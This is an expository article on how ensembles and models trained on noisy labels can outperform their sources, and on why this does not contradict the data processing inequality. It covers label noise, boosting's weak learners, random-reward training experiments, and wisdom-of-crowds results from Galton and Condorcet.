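# Combining weak learners to outperform their training data, and the information-theoretic objection

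## What it means to do better than the training data

Machine learning fits a model, which is a computer program, to a set of examples so that it can handle new cases. People, older models and rough rules supply the examples, and all of them make mistakes. A model can still make fewer mistakes than its examples contain. Similarly, a group of poor predictors can be more accurate together than any of them is alone. Neither effect is certain, and both depend on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are.

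Suppose someone labels 10,000 emails "spam" or "not spam" to train a spam filter, and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, regardless of the email. About 7,000 of the labels are correct. A model trained only on this data classifies 95% of new emails correctly when checked against the truth, which makes it 25 percentage points more accurate than the labels it learned from. The numbers are invented, but results like this are ordinary.

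Suppose 1,000 of the emails contain the same fake invoice, so all of them are spam. About 700 carry the mark "spam" and about 300 the mark "not spam". A model that treats these emails alike has to give one answer for the whole thousand, and "spam" fits the marks best. That answer is right every time. The 300 bad marks do no damage here, because they follow no pattern that the model could pick up. (A model with room to memorise every email separately could copy all 300 mistakes.)

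It also matters which answer key does the scoring. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the arithmetic for yes/no questions. Write η for the share of wrong marks and R for the model's true error rate. On fresh emails with equally careless marks, the model and the mark disagree in two situations: the model is wrong and the mark is right, with probability R(1 − η), or the model is right and the mark is wrong, with probability η(1 − R). Added together:

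disagreement = η + R(1 − 2η)

With η at 0.3, a perfect filter disagrees with 30% of the marks, and a filter that errs on 5% of emails disagrees with 32%. So the 95% filter looks 68% accurate when checked against the bad marks. Training on these marks still works because, by the formula, expected disagreement rises with true error whenever η is below one half. The model that best fits a large enough set of bad marks is therefore also the one with the lowest true error. From here on, a "score" means a score against the correct answers.

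### Sources and their errors

A *source* is a person, model or rule whose answers we combine or use as training data. A *predictor* is anything that takes an input and returns an answer, including the sources and the model that learns from them. An *ensemble* is a set of predictors plus a way of combining their outputs into one, usually an average for numbers and a *majority vote* for yes/no answers. The spam filter is a single model, but it effectively took a majority vote among the marks on the thousand fake invoices, which is why combining predictors and learning from bad data belong in the same discussion.

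Wrong answers in training data are called *label noise*, where a label is the answer attached to an example. The noise is *random* if it is unrelated to the input, as in the spam example, and *systematic* if certain inputs tend to get certain wrong labels. If 3,000 of the 10,000 emails were instead legitimate shop newsletters, and the person labeling them marked all the newsletters as spam but got everything else right, the labels would again be 70% correct. But the model would learn this pattern of mistakes and score about 70% on similar emails, and more emails labeled by the same person would not help. If that person had mislabeled only 40% of the newsletters, most newsletters would still have the correct label, and the model could still learn to classify them correctly.

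*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) divides label noise more finely, by what the error rate depends on. In "symmetric" noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true answer, as with someone who misses a lot of spam but rarely marks a legitimate email as spam. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the particular input. The paper's examples include a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with specks until it looks like an 8, and most people would misread it that way.

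*Error correlation* is the degree to which predictors make the same mistakes on the same inputs. Google's *intro to decision forests*, a page for software developers, gives the extreme case, in which combining ten copies of one model does no better than using the model alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two predictors both get wrong and measures how often they give the same wrong answer. It leaves out the other questions because two good predictors agree mostly by both being right. If two students miss the same twelve questions on a test with four options per question, and choose the same wrong option on ten of them, the measure is 83%, where random picks among the wrong options would give about 33%. The students need not have copied, because one wrong option may be closer to the truth than the others. The measure is useless for yes/no questions,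 which have only one wrong answer, so for those it is better to count how often both predictors are wrong at once. If two predictors each err 30% of the time, they will both be wrong on 9% of the questions if they are independent and on 30% if they are identical.

When answers are numbers, we can write the shared part of the error separately. Suppose people guess how many beans are in a jar that holds 200, and the thick glass makes their guesses 80 too high on average. Guesses of 250, 290 and 300 are too high by 50, 90 and 100, or 80 − 30, 80 + 10 and 80 + 20. The average guess is 280, because the individual remainders cancel and leave the shared 80, which is called the *common error*.

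Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, split the error in repeated answers from one language model in the same way. They point out that the shared part remains under any combining rule where adding 80 to every guess adds 80 to the result. The median is such a rule, so using it instead of the average doesn't remove the shared error. Correcting that error requires information from outside the guesses, such as a few jars with a known count.

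### Two meanings of "weak learner"

"Weak learner" has a strict meaning and a loose one, and confusing them makes some claims sound much better supported than they are.

The term "weak learner" has a strict meaning in the theory of boosting, a family of methods that build an accurate predictor out of many crude ones. A learner is a procedure that takes in examples and returns a predictor. Schapire (1990) described a weak learning algorithm as one whose output does only "slightly better" than random guessing, and credited the notion to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard condition for yes/no questions. For some fixed margin γ above zero, the predictor's total error must be at most 1/2 − γ under every distribution of correctly labelled examples.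 The margin is measured from 1/2 because that is the error of a fair coin.

Weak learners must beat chance under every distribution over the examples, which is a strong requirement. If a predictor is right on seven examples out of ten, the examples can be reweighted so that the seven hits together carry half the weight and the three misses carry the other half. Its weighted error is then one half, the same as a coin's. Any fixed predictor that makes mistakes fails under some such weighting, so a weak learner has to respond to the new weights with a different predictor that again beats chance by γ. Being right 70% of the time therefore does not by itself make a person or a language model a weak learner in the strict sense. The condition also assumes correct labels, so the classical boosting guarantee does not by itself cover training data full of errors.

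Used loosely, "weak learner" means little more than "a predictor that could be better". The Next Web (2020), explaining ensembles to general readers, applies it to four models that miss a target of 95% accuracy, so a model at 94% would qualify. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary piece from Programmable Mutter, is closer to the theory because it uses the term for models that may be "barely better than chance". But it also means finished models and sets no condition about reweighting. The loose sense does no harm as long as nobody applies the theorem that relies on the strict definition to it.

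### Four things a model can beat

A claim that some model "outperformed its training data" can refer to at least four comparisons.

Doing better than the training data can mean beating any of four baselines. The lowest is usually the *average source*, the mean of the sources' scores. If a randomly chosen source supplies each training answer, this is also the share of correct answers in the data, so beating it is the most literal way to do better than the data. Another is the *best source*, the one with the highest score. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "transcendence" to mean beating this source. The other two are the *combined vote* of the sources and the *model trained on correct labels*, which is the same kind of model with the same inputs, but with every wrong answer in its training data corrected.

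Suppose three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, answer 100 yes/no questions and score 60, 70 and 80. The score of their majority vote depends on which questions each person misses. If Ada misses questions 1–40, Ben 31–60 and Cleo 61–80, then two people are wrong together only on questions 31–40, and the vote scores 90, above both their average of 70 and the best individual score of 80. If instead Ada misses 1–40, Ben 1–30 and Cleo 31–50, their individual scores stay the same, but two people are wrong on every question from 1 to 40, and the vote scores 60, below their average.

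A small model and a large model have learned from these three people's answers to other, similar questions. Suppose the small model scores 75 on the hundred questions and the large one scores 85, however the errors are distributed.

| | Errors scattered | Errors overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Average source | 70 | 70 |
| Best source (Cleo) | 80 | 80 |
| Majority vote | 90 | 60 |
| Small model, trained on the three people | 75 | 75 |
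| Small model, trained on correct labels | 75 | 75 |
| Large model, trained on the three people | 85 | 85 |
| Large model, trained on correct labels | 95 | 95 |

The small model beats the average source but loses to Cleo. With overlapping errors, it also beats the vote by 15 points. It does as well as it would have with perfect labels, so it loses to Cleo because it is too small to do the task any better, not because of mistakes in its data. The large model beats Cleo, but with scattered errors it loses to the vote and scores 10 points lower than it would have with correct labels. Success on one of these comparisons guarantees success on another in only one case. A model that beats the best source also beats the average source, since the best can never be below the average.

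Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that beating one of three baselines, the vote (in their case a weighted average), the best source or the correct-label model, does not imply beating another. Their proof covers models whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels, with squared error as the score. For the simplest of these models, no version can outperform the one trained on correct labels. For others, a version trained on wrong labels can, because the label errors can happen to offset the model's own bias.

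The relevant comparison depends on what the alternative was. Someone who could have asked Cleo should compare the model with the best source, although identifying Cleo as the best source requires an answer key, which may not exist. Counting votes requires no answer key, but it does require several answers to each question. Where those exist, a model that only matches the vote adds little accuracy, though it may be cheaper to run or able to answer questions that nobody has voted on.

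### Bits, coins and unreliable reports

Scores count right answers. Information theory counts something else, and the two can come far apart.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at yet has an entropy of one bit, the amount that one well-chosen yes/no question settles. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the formula is

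H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives about 0.88 bits for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. That coin is lopsided, but the next toss is still mostly a mystery.

*Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. For example, suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and shouts the result, but gets it wrong 30% of the time, whether it lands heads or tails. X is the actual result and Y is the shout. Before the shout, the uncertainty about X is one bit. After a shout of "heads", the probability of heads is 70%, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and a shout of "tails" leaves the same amount. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits, so a shout that is 70% reliable provides much less than 70% of the information about the result. At 90% reliability it provides 0.53 bits, and at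 50% it provides none.

Accuracy doesn't measure how much information a prediction provides. A friend who is wrong every time provides the full bit, because the listener can reverse the call. A desert weather forecaster who says "no rain" every day may be right 99% of the time but provides zero bits, because the forecast never changes with the weather.

Correlation between errors also affects how much information several sources provide together. If three friends each look at the coin and err independently 30% of the time, their reports together provide about 0.31 bits of information about it. If two of them only repeat what the third said, the total is 0.12 bits, the same as from one report. Processing that report afterwards cannot raise the total, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. A filter that learns from labels that are 70% correct and scores 95% seems at first to violate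 this theorem.

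## The objection: processing data cannot add information

Training is a computation that takes in data and produces a model. If 30% of the labels on a set of emails are wrong, and nobody recorded which ones, it is hard to see how arithmetic on those same labels could correct the mistakes. Similarly, software can sharpen a blurred photograph, but it can't recover the number on a plate if the blur wiped it out. By this reasoning, a model that seems to outperform its data must have received information from another source or been given an easy test.

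People who study such systems take the objection seriously. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analyse models that train on their own outputs with no outside feedback. They concede on their first page that this seems to contradict the data processing inequality.

### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the part of the world we want to learn about, such as the true rule for telling spam from legitimate mail. Let D be the dataset and Z the trained model. D depends on X, because the person labeling looked at real emails. Z depends on D and on whatever random numbers the training program draws, for example to shuffle the emails. The theorem needs one assumption, which is that X influences Z only through D. Mathematicians write this as X → D → Z and call it a Markov chain. The conclusion is

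I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

so the model holds at most as many bits about the world as the dataset does.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. It uses *conditional* mutual information, written I(X;Z|D), which is the number of bits that Z provides about X to someone who already has D. By the chain rule, the information in two things together is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. Taking D and Z in either order gives two expressions for the same total:

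I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

Someone who has the dataset learns nothing more about the world from the model, since the model is just the dataset plus some unrelated random numbers. So I(X;Z|D) is zero, and setting the two lines equal leaves

I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z)

The last term is the information lost in training. It can't be negative, because on average extra data never increase uncertainty, and the inequality follows.

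Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that processing preserves all the information when it renames outcomes one for one, such as "spam" to "1" and "not spam" to "0". Merging outcomes can lose information. Random numbers don't add information about the truth. A lucky draw may produce a good model, but someone with no other access to the truth can't tell which draws are lucky.

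The same argument covers a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, show that if each round's model comes only from the previous one, its information about the target skill cannot rise. They also ran such a loop for 15 rounds, and accuracy peaked at round 4 and later declined. The theorem does not explain that decline, because the run checked the model's answers against the true ones, which brought in information from outside the loop.

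All of this is about averages over chance, and a single object such as one particular novel has no obvious probabilities attached. Kolmogorov complexity fills the gap. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, so it is small for a million zeros and about a million for a million coin tosses. The information that x and y share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), up to a constant, or roughly what one saves by describing them together. Leonid Levin was the first to prove that processing can't raise this quantity by much either. In the form Grünwald and Vitányi give, for any computable function f,

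I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + a constant

The term K(f) accounts for information that the program itself can add. For example, a spam filter that ships with a list of known fraudsters contains information that the labels did not. If the processing uses random numbers, the chance of gaining d bits by luck shrinks like 2^(−d), so the chance of gaining 20 bits is roughly one in a million.

### Are imitators bounded by the people they imitate?

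The objection comes up most often about language models, which learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. It holds that such a model can't be smarter than the smartest of those people. The AGI Friday newsletter issue *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* lays out this argument in order to refute it, and its author admits to having long been confused about it.

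In a well-known reply on the forum LessWrong, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can easily make this list by picking the primes first and multiplying them. But to predict the primes that follow a product, a model has to factor it, which no language model can do for large primes. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section by reporting what happened, while a predictor has to work out what will happen. Predicting exactly which slip a person will make also takes more skill than making the slip.

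One commenter on the post saw no reason to think that real models, with limited size and data, would ever get that good at prediction. Another objected that you can infer very little about what a model will do from what its training score would ideally reward. Yudkowsky replied that he was disputing only the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. Neither objection refutes that narrower point, because the training score keeps rewarding better prediction past the human level, whether or not any given model gets there. One later reviewer called the question academic by 2024, because developers had stopped relying on text prediction alone.

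*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, another LessWrong post, argues that a model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of any one member, because training on many writers averages away their random mistakes. A commenter asked why most of the mistakes couldn't come from shared bias, in which case averaging would help little. The post also treats any departure from the most likely next word as noise, and another reader pointed out that some of these departures might be creative.

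The most useful exchange under that post is about a thought experiment in which a model trained on scientific papers up to 2010 is given titles and dates from 2020 and asked to produce the papers. One commenter replied that a 2020 paper might describe a bacterium nobody had seen in 2010, which nothing in the training data describes. Another mentioned Darwin, who predicted a moth with a very long proboscis from the shape of an orchid. Old data can imply more than anyone has noticed, but no model can recover a fact that left no trace in the data. The data processing inequality applies to the bacterium. It isn't an objection to the prime number example, because a product determines its prime factors and only the computing power to find them is missing.

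### Bits and right answers

The theorem limits information about the world, but the claim that a model "can't beat its data" is about accuracy, and usually means that the model can't be more accurate than a typical label in its training data.

Three people vote on a yes/no question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

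| | Bits about the answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.119 | 70% |
| All three votes | 0.305 | 78.4% at best |
| Their majority | 0.247 | 78.4% |

Here X is the right answer, D is the set of three votes and Z is the majority. The inequality holds, since 0.247 is less than 0.305. It doesn't compare the majority with a single vote, so the increase from 0.119 to 0.247 bits doesn't violate it. Taking the majority discards 0.058 bits, but the result is still 8.4 percentage points more accurate than a single vote.

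The lost information is whether the vote was unanimous. A unanimous vote is right about 93% of the time, while a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one person alone. The majority answer is "yes" in both cases, so someone who hears only that answer can't tell how far to trust it. Knowing the split would help them decide how much to bet, but it wouldn't change which answer is the better guess.

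Accuracy can also rise without any change in information. If a friend always calls a fair coin wrong, reversing the calls raises their accuracy from zero to 100%, but the information they carry stays at one bit per flip.

The objection is still right that information limits accuracy. By Fano's inequality, answering a fair yes/no question correctly with probability p takes at least 1 − H(p) bits. With 0.305 bits, no way of processing the votes can be right more than about 81% of the time. But this limit depends on the whole dataset and is well above the 70% accuracy of a single vote.

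With more data the cap rises quickly. In the spam example, a single mark on the fake invoice says little about whether it is spam, but the thousand marks together provide practically the whole bit, because a 700–300 split the wrong way round would be a freak event. A filter that gets all thousand right has extracted what was there. (For a new email the filter also has the email itself to go on, and that was never part of D.)

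The objection does hold for the newsletters. If the labeler marks every newsletter as spam, the labels look exactly as they would if newsletters really were spam, so nothing in D distinguishes a mistaken labeler from a correct one.

A model's score also depends on how it turns its probabilities into answers. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) analyzes a model trained to reproduce another model's output distribution. The best possible result is an exact copy, so pure imitation has no built-in tendency to improve on the original. On the fake invoices, a model that perfectly imitates the marks calls each one "spam" with probability 70% and scores about 70%. If the same model, with the same information about spam, always gives its more probable answer, it scores 100%.

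Huang and colleagues answer their own puzzle similarly. They discuss the hypothesis that a model contains "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, and that self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach without creating any new knowledge.

### When a training loop can gain information

Many developers now train models on data that other programs generated, and the results range from excellent to useless. Li and colleagues propose a test to tell the cases apart. Let S be any outside signal that affects training, such as the verdict of a program that checks proofs or runs code. The model now depends on D and S together, and the same theorem gives

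I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term is the information the signal provides about the world beyond what the data already contain. If it is above zero, the process is *information-open*, and the model can end up with more information than D held. If it is zero, the process is *information-closed*, and the old limit applies. A chess program that plays against itself is open, even though it generates every game, because the rules determine who won. Zenil and colleagues make much the same distinction between loops that only copy themselves and loops with an independent way to judge success.

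The signal can be quite noisy. Li and colleagues had a language model grade 1,000 answers against a list of requirements, sixteen times each. It gave identical verdicts all sixteen times on only 24% of the answers, but training on its grades still worked well. They think this is because the disagreements were random and cancelled out over many examples, whereas a consistent bias would have added up.

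The criterion is correct about information, but it doesn't reliably predict accuracy. An open process can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a fourth person joins the three voters, also right 70% of the time and independent of the rest. The new vote is an outside signal worth about 0.075 bits, so the process is open, but the best achievable accuracy remains 78.4%. This is because the fourth vote can turn a 2–1 split into 3–1 or a tie, and neither gives a reason to switch sides. A closed process can also raise accuracy, as the majority vote and the reversed coin calls show.

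It is also easy to mistake a signal for an external one. Li and colleagues list frozen judges (models that grade answers and are no longer updated) among their examples of external signals. A frozen judge that learned only from D adds no information to D, because it is itself derived from D. It can restore information that the trained model has lost, but no more than D contained.

Li and colleagues go further and call collapse a predicted outcome of closed loops. The theorem alone doesn't support that, since it allows information to hold steady forever. To conclude that information falls, they add that real training uses limited samples and imperfect methods, which is plausible but is an observation about practice. In their example, a judge that made up its own grading rules and trained on its own past verdicts grew harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers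 it was grading stayed the same. This is a failure, but they measured acceptance rates, not information. They describe their framework as mainly qualitative, and the criterion as "largely a formalization of an intuitive observation".

### Rewards from a coin toss

Some experiments come close to testing whether accuracy can rise when the training signal carries no information about which answers are correct. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on whether the answer is correct, but several groups have assigned rewards at random.

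*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and the effect mostly vanished on a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found a clear gain for the Qwen model and little or none for a Llama model.

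One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Other researchers think that a technical feature of the training method strengthens the model's existing habits, or that stronger models suffer less from badly placed rewards. The question is still unsettled, according to the review. But all three explanations attribute the gain to something in the model before the coin tosses began, so none conflicts with the inequality.

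Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems and two snapshots of one model, OLMo-2, from different points in its original training. They collected a fixed set of answers from each snapshot, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both snapshots on both sets. The later snapshot started at 13.5% accuracy. Over 16 runs, it gained an average of 13.7 points from its own answers and 4.5 points from the earlier snapshot's answers. The earlier snapshot started at 2.5% and gained 2.9 points from the later snapshot's answers and 0.6 points from its own.

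One run of the later snapshot reached 80%, but the averages are better evidence. Picking out the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, which is the kind of outside signal the experiment was meant to exclude.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random strings of text and again gave random rewards, this time to a snapshot that started at 20.5%. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. There was no problem to solve in either case, so the instruction was apparently enough to bring out a way of working that random rewards could reinforce in some runs. Some of the gain may come only from a habit of laying out answers in the required format.

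Mao and colleagues also point out that information in this sense is an odd measure for mathematics. A properly stated problem has one answer, which the question already determines, so the remaining uncertainty is zero bits even if nobody can solve it. Likewise, a proof checker provides zero bits about whether a proof is valid, because the proof and the rules of logic already settle that. Yet proof checkers are among the most successful outside signals that Li and colleagues describe. They are informative only to someone who has not done, or cannot do, all the computation.

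## Juries and crowds: averaging independent guesses

The simplest way to combine sources is to ask several people the same question and take the majority or average of their answers. This involves no training, so simple arithmetic is enough to show where the gain comes from and what limits it.

### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors could pay sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, which was 9 pounds, or 0.8%, above the actual weight of 1,198. Half of the individual guesses were below 1,162 or above 1,236.

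Both of the main figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014) checked the original worksheets for *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight was 1,197. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft and then apparently changed the wrong number to make the sums agree. The mean guess, which he published after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, the same as the true weight.

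One entrant also guessed 1,197 and won, so the average tied with the best of 787 people, some of them butchers and farmers. Going by Galton's table, roughly one entrant in ten came closer than the median, or middle, guess.

Galton preferred the median because it works like a majority vote. If the entrants were asked whether the ox weighs more than 1,100 pounds, then 1,101, and so on, the majority would switch from yes to no at the median. The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the crowd, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further off, and likewise for those who guessed above it if the truth lies below.

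One contest is only an anecdote, and people retell the contests that came out well. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* is better evidence, with 1,000 questions on 50 topics and nearly 2,000 participants. Taking all the questions together, the crowd did better than its average member.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out the case of yes/no questions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

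For n voters, this probability is the sum of

C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. With three voters at 60%, it is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%.

| Voters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
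| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With n voters who are each right with probability p = 0.6, the share of correct votes averages 60% and typically varies by √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 15 percentage points for 11 voters and 5 for 101. The majority is wrong when the share falls more than 10 points below average, to under 50%, which happens often with 11 voters and rarely with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the share approaches 40% as the group grows, so the majority becomes more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 51% of the time, larger groups become more accurate, but it takes about 10,000 voters for the majority to be right 98% of the time.

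A majority vote can be less accurate than its individual voters even when each is right more than half the time overall, as Zhu (2013) shows in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each juror votes to convict 90% of the guilty ones and 60% of the innocent ones. Each juror is then right 65% of the time. But most jurors vote to convict in either case, so a very large jury convicts everybody and is right only 50% of the time. This doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, because these jurors aren't independent in his sense. As in the newsletter problem, they tend to be wrong together, in this case whenever the defendant is innocent.

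Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but they still hear the same witnesses. Suppose the evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each juror is right 70% of the time in those cases and 30% of the time in the rest. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall, as in the table, but a majority vote of 11 is right only 71% of the time, and no jury, however large, can exceed 75%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) proves a similar result for the median of numerical guesses. Larger groups are more reliable as long as people are competent more often than not, but they don't become infallible if the shared evidence is sometimes misleading.

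### What averaging removes and what it leaves

For numerical guesses, the effect of shared mistakes fits in one formula. Suppose each of n guesses has variance σ², the average squared distance from its expected value, and each pair of guesses has correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that two guesses vary independently, at least for this purpose, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so for n guesses it is

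nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The average is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ at zero, this is σ²/n, so the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Wallis gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of Galton's tickets as 61.9 pounds. If the guesses were independent and centred on the truth, the average of 787 of them would typically miss by about 2 pounds. Galton's crowd was a little lucky to hit the weight exactly, but a miss of 10 pounds would have been surprising.

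As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n vanishes and ρσ² remains. Take σ as 60 pounds and ρ as 0.2. The average of 100 guesses has a standard deviation of 27.4 pounds, and the average of a million has one of 26.8, so the other 999,900 people contribute about half a pound. Five independent people would do as well as the million, because σ²/n equals ρσ² when n is 1/ρ. (Zhu suggests the same rule of thumb for large panels of correlated voters.)

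Bias is a separate problem. It is the amount b by which guesses are too high or too low on average over many such questions, like the 80 extra beans in the thick glass jar. It stays the same whatever n is:

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

On any single question, b can't be distinguished from the shared part of the variation, and the two add up to the common error. ρ can't be estimated from a single contest either, because shifting everybody's guess by the same 30 pounds doesn't change how spread out the guesses are.

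*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used data from a Dutch casino chain to analyse three yearly contests in which visitors guessed the number of objects in a giant plastic champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 casino chips. The ordinary average of 407,622 guesses was about ten times too high because a few enormous guesses dominated it. In the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n guesses), a guess of half the true number cancels a guess of twice the true number. This mean was still 86% too high and beat only about half of the individual guesses. In 2013 and 2014 it was 19% and 32% too low, respectively, but beat 90% and 84% of them. With hundreds of thousands of guesses, chance variation between individuals can't explain errors of that size.

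Averaging can also introduce a mistake that nobody made. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's total is the product of their other two figures. Their average estimates are €103,000 per worker, 30 million workers and a total of about €3,016 billion, but €103,000 times 30 million is €3,090 billion.

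### Beating the average member

There is one guarantee that needs no assumptions about independence or bias. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numbers. They used the word "ambiguity" for the spread of the guesses around their own average, and the result goes by the name *ambiguity decomposition*:

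squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

To see why, let t be the truth, m the average guess and x one person's guess. That person's error is x − t = (x − m) + (m − t). Square both sides and average over everybody. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), averages to zero because the deviations above and below m cancel. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of m, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the formula.

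Suppose a town is 20 km away and three people guess 18, 21 and 27. Their errors are −2, 1 and 7, with squares 4, 1 and 49, which average 18. The average guess is 22. The guesses differ from it by −4, −1 and 5, with squares 16, 1 and 25, so the spread, which is the average of these squares, is 14. The average guess is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, which equals 18 − 14.

The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. But the person who guessed 21 is off by only 1 and beats the average guess. The average guess beats the best member only when the spread is larger than the difference between the average squared error and the best member's squared error. Here that difference is 18 − 1 = 17, and the spread is only 14.

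The guarantee also holds when the crowd is badly biased, but it is less useful. If all three guesses were 4 km higher, the spread would still be 14, but the average squared error would rise to 50. The average guess would be 26 km, with a squared error of 36. That is lower than 50, as the guarantee requires, but the guess is still 6 km off.

Krogh and Vedelsby point out that measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the right answer. Since the squared error of the averaged guess can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, so wide disagreement means at least one guess is far off. Close agreement doesn't show that the guesses are accurate, because everyone may share the same mistake. More disagreement helps only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' average squared error. Adding wild guesses increases both.

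Yes/no votes have no such guarantee. The majority vote of Ada, Ben and Cleo scored 60 when their errors overlapped, below their average of 70. *When are ensembles really effective?*, by Theisen, Kim and colleagues, reports that a majority vote can have up to twice the average error rate of its members. Suppose that on 40% of the questions, 51 of 101 voters are wrong, and on the rest everyone is right. The average voter is wrong about 20% of the time and the majority 40% of the time. Theisen and colleagues consider such cases pathological and found none in the ensembles of models they tested.

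### Guessing a distance, together and alone

The blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to guess the distance from Paris to Moscow (2,486 km), then asked them to guess again. Nearly 7,000 answered both times. In *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, he reports that a single guess was off by 918 km, the combined guess of a random pair by 714 km, and the combined guess of a crowd of 100 by about 240 km. He mostly used geometric means, both to combine the guesses and to summarise the errors, because some answers were absurd.

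The full crowd did worse than a typical crowd of 100. An error the readers shared is a more likely explanation than bad luck, which was Alexander's. The crowds of 100 came from the same pool of readers, so their combined guesses scatter around the full crowd's, and some land close to the truth by chance. A geometric mean of the errors gives those very small errors a lot of weight. Alexander also fitted a curve on which the error falls to zero for an infinite crowd, but he says he assumed this and didn't test it.

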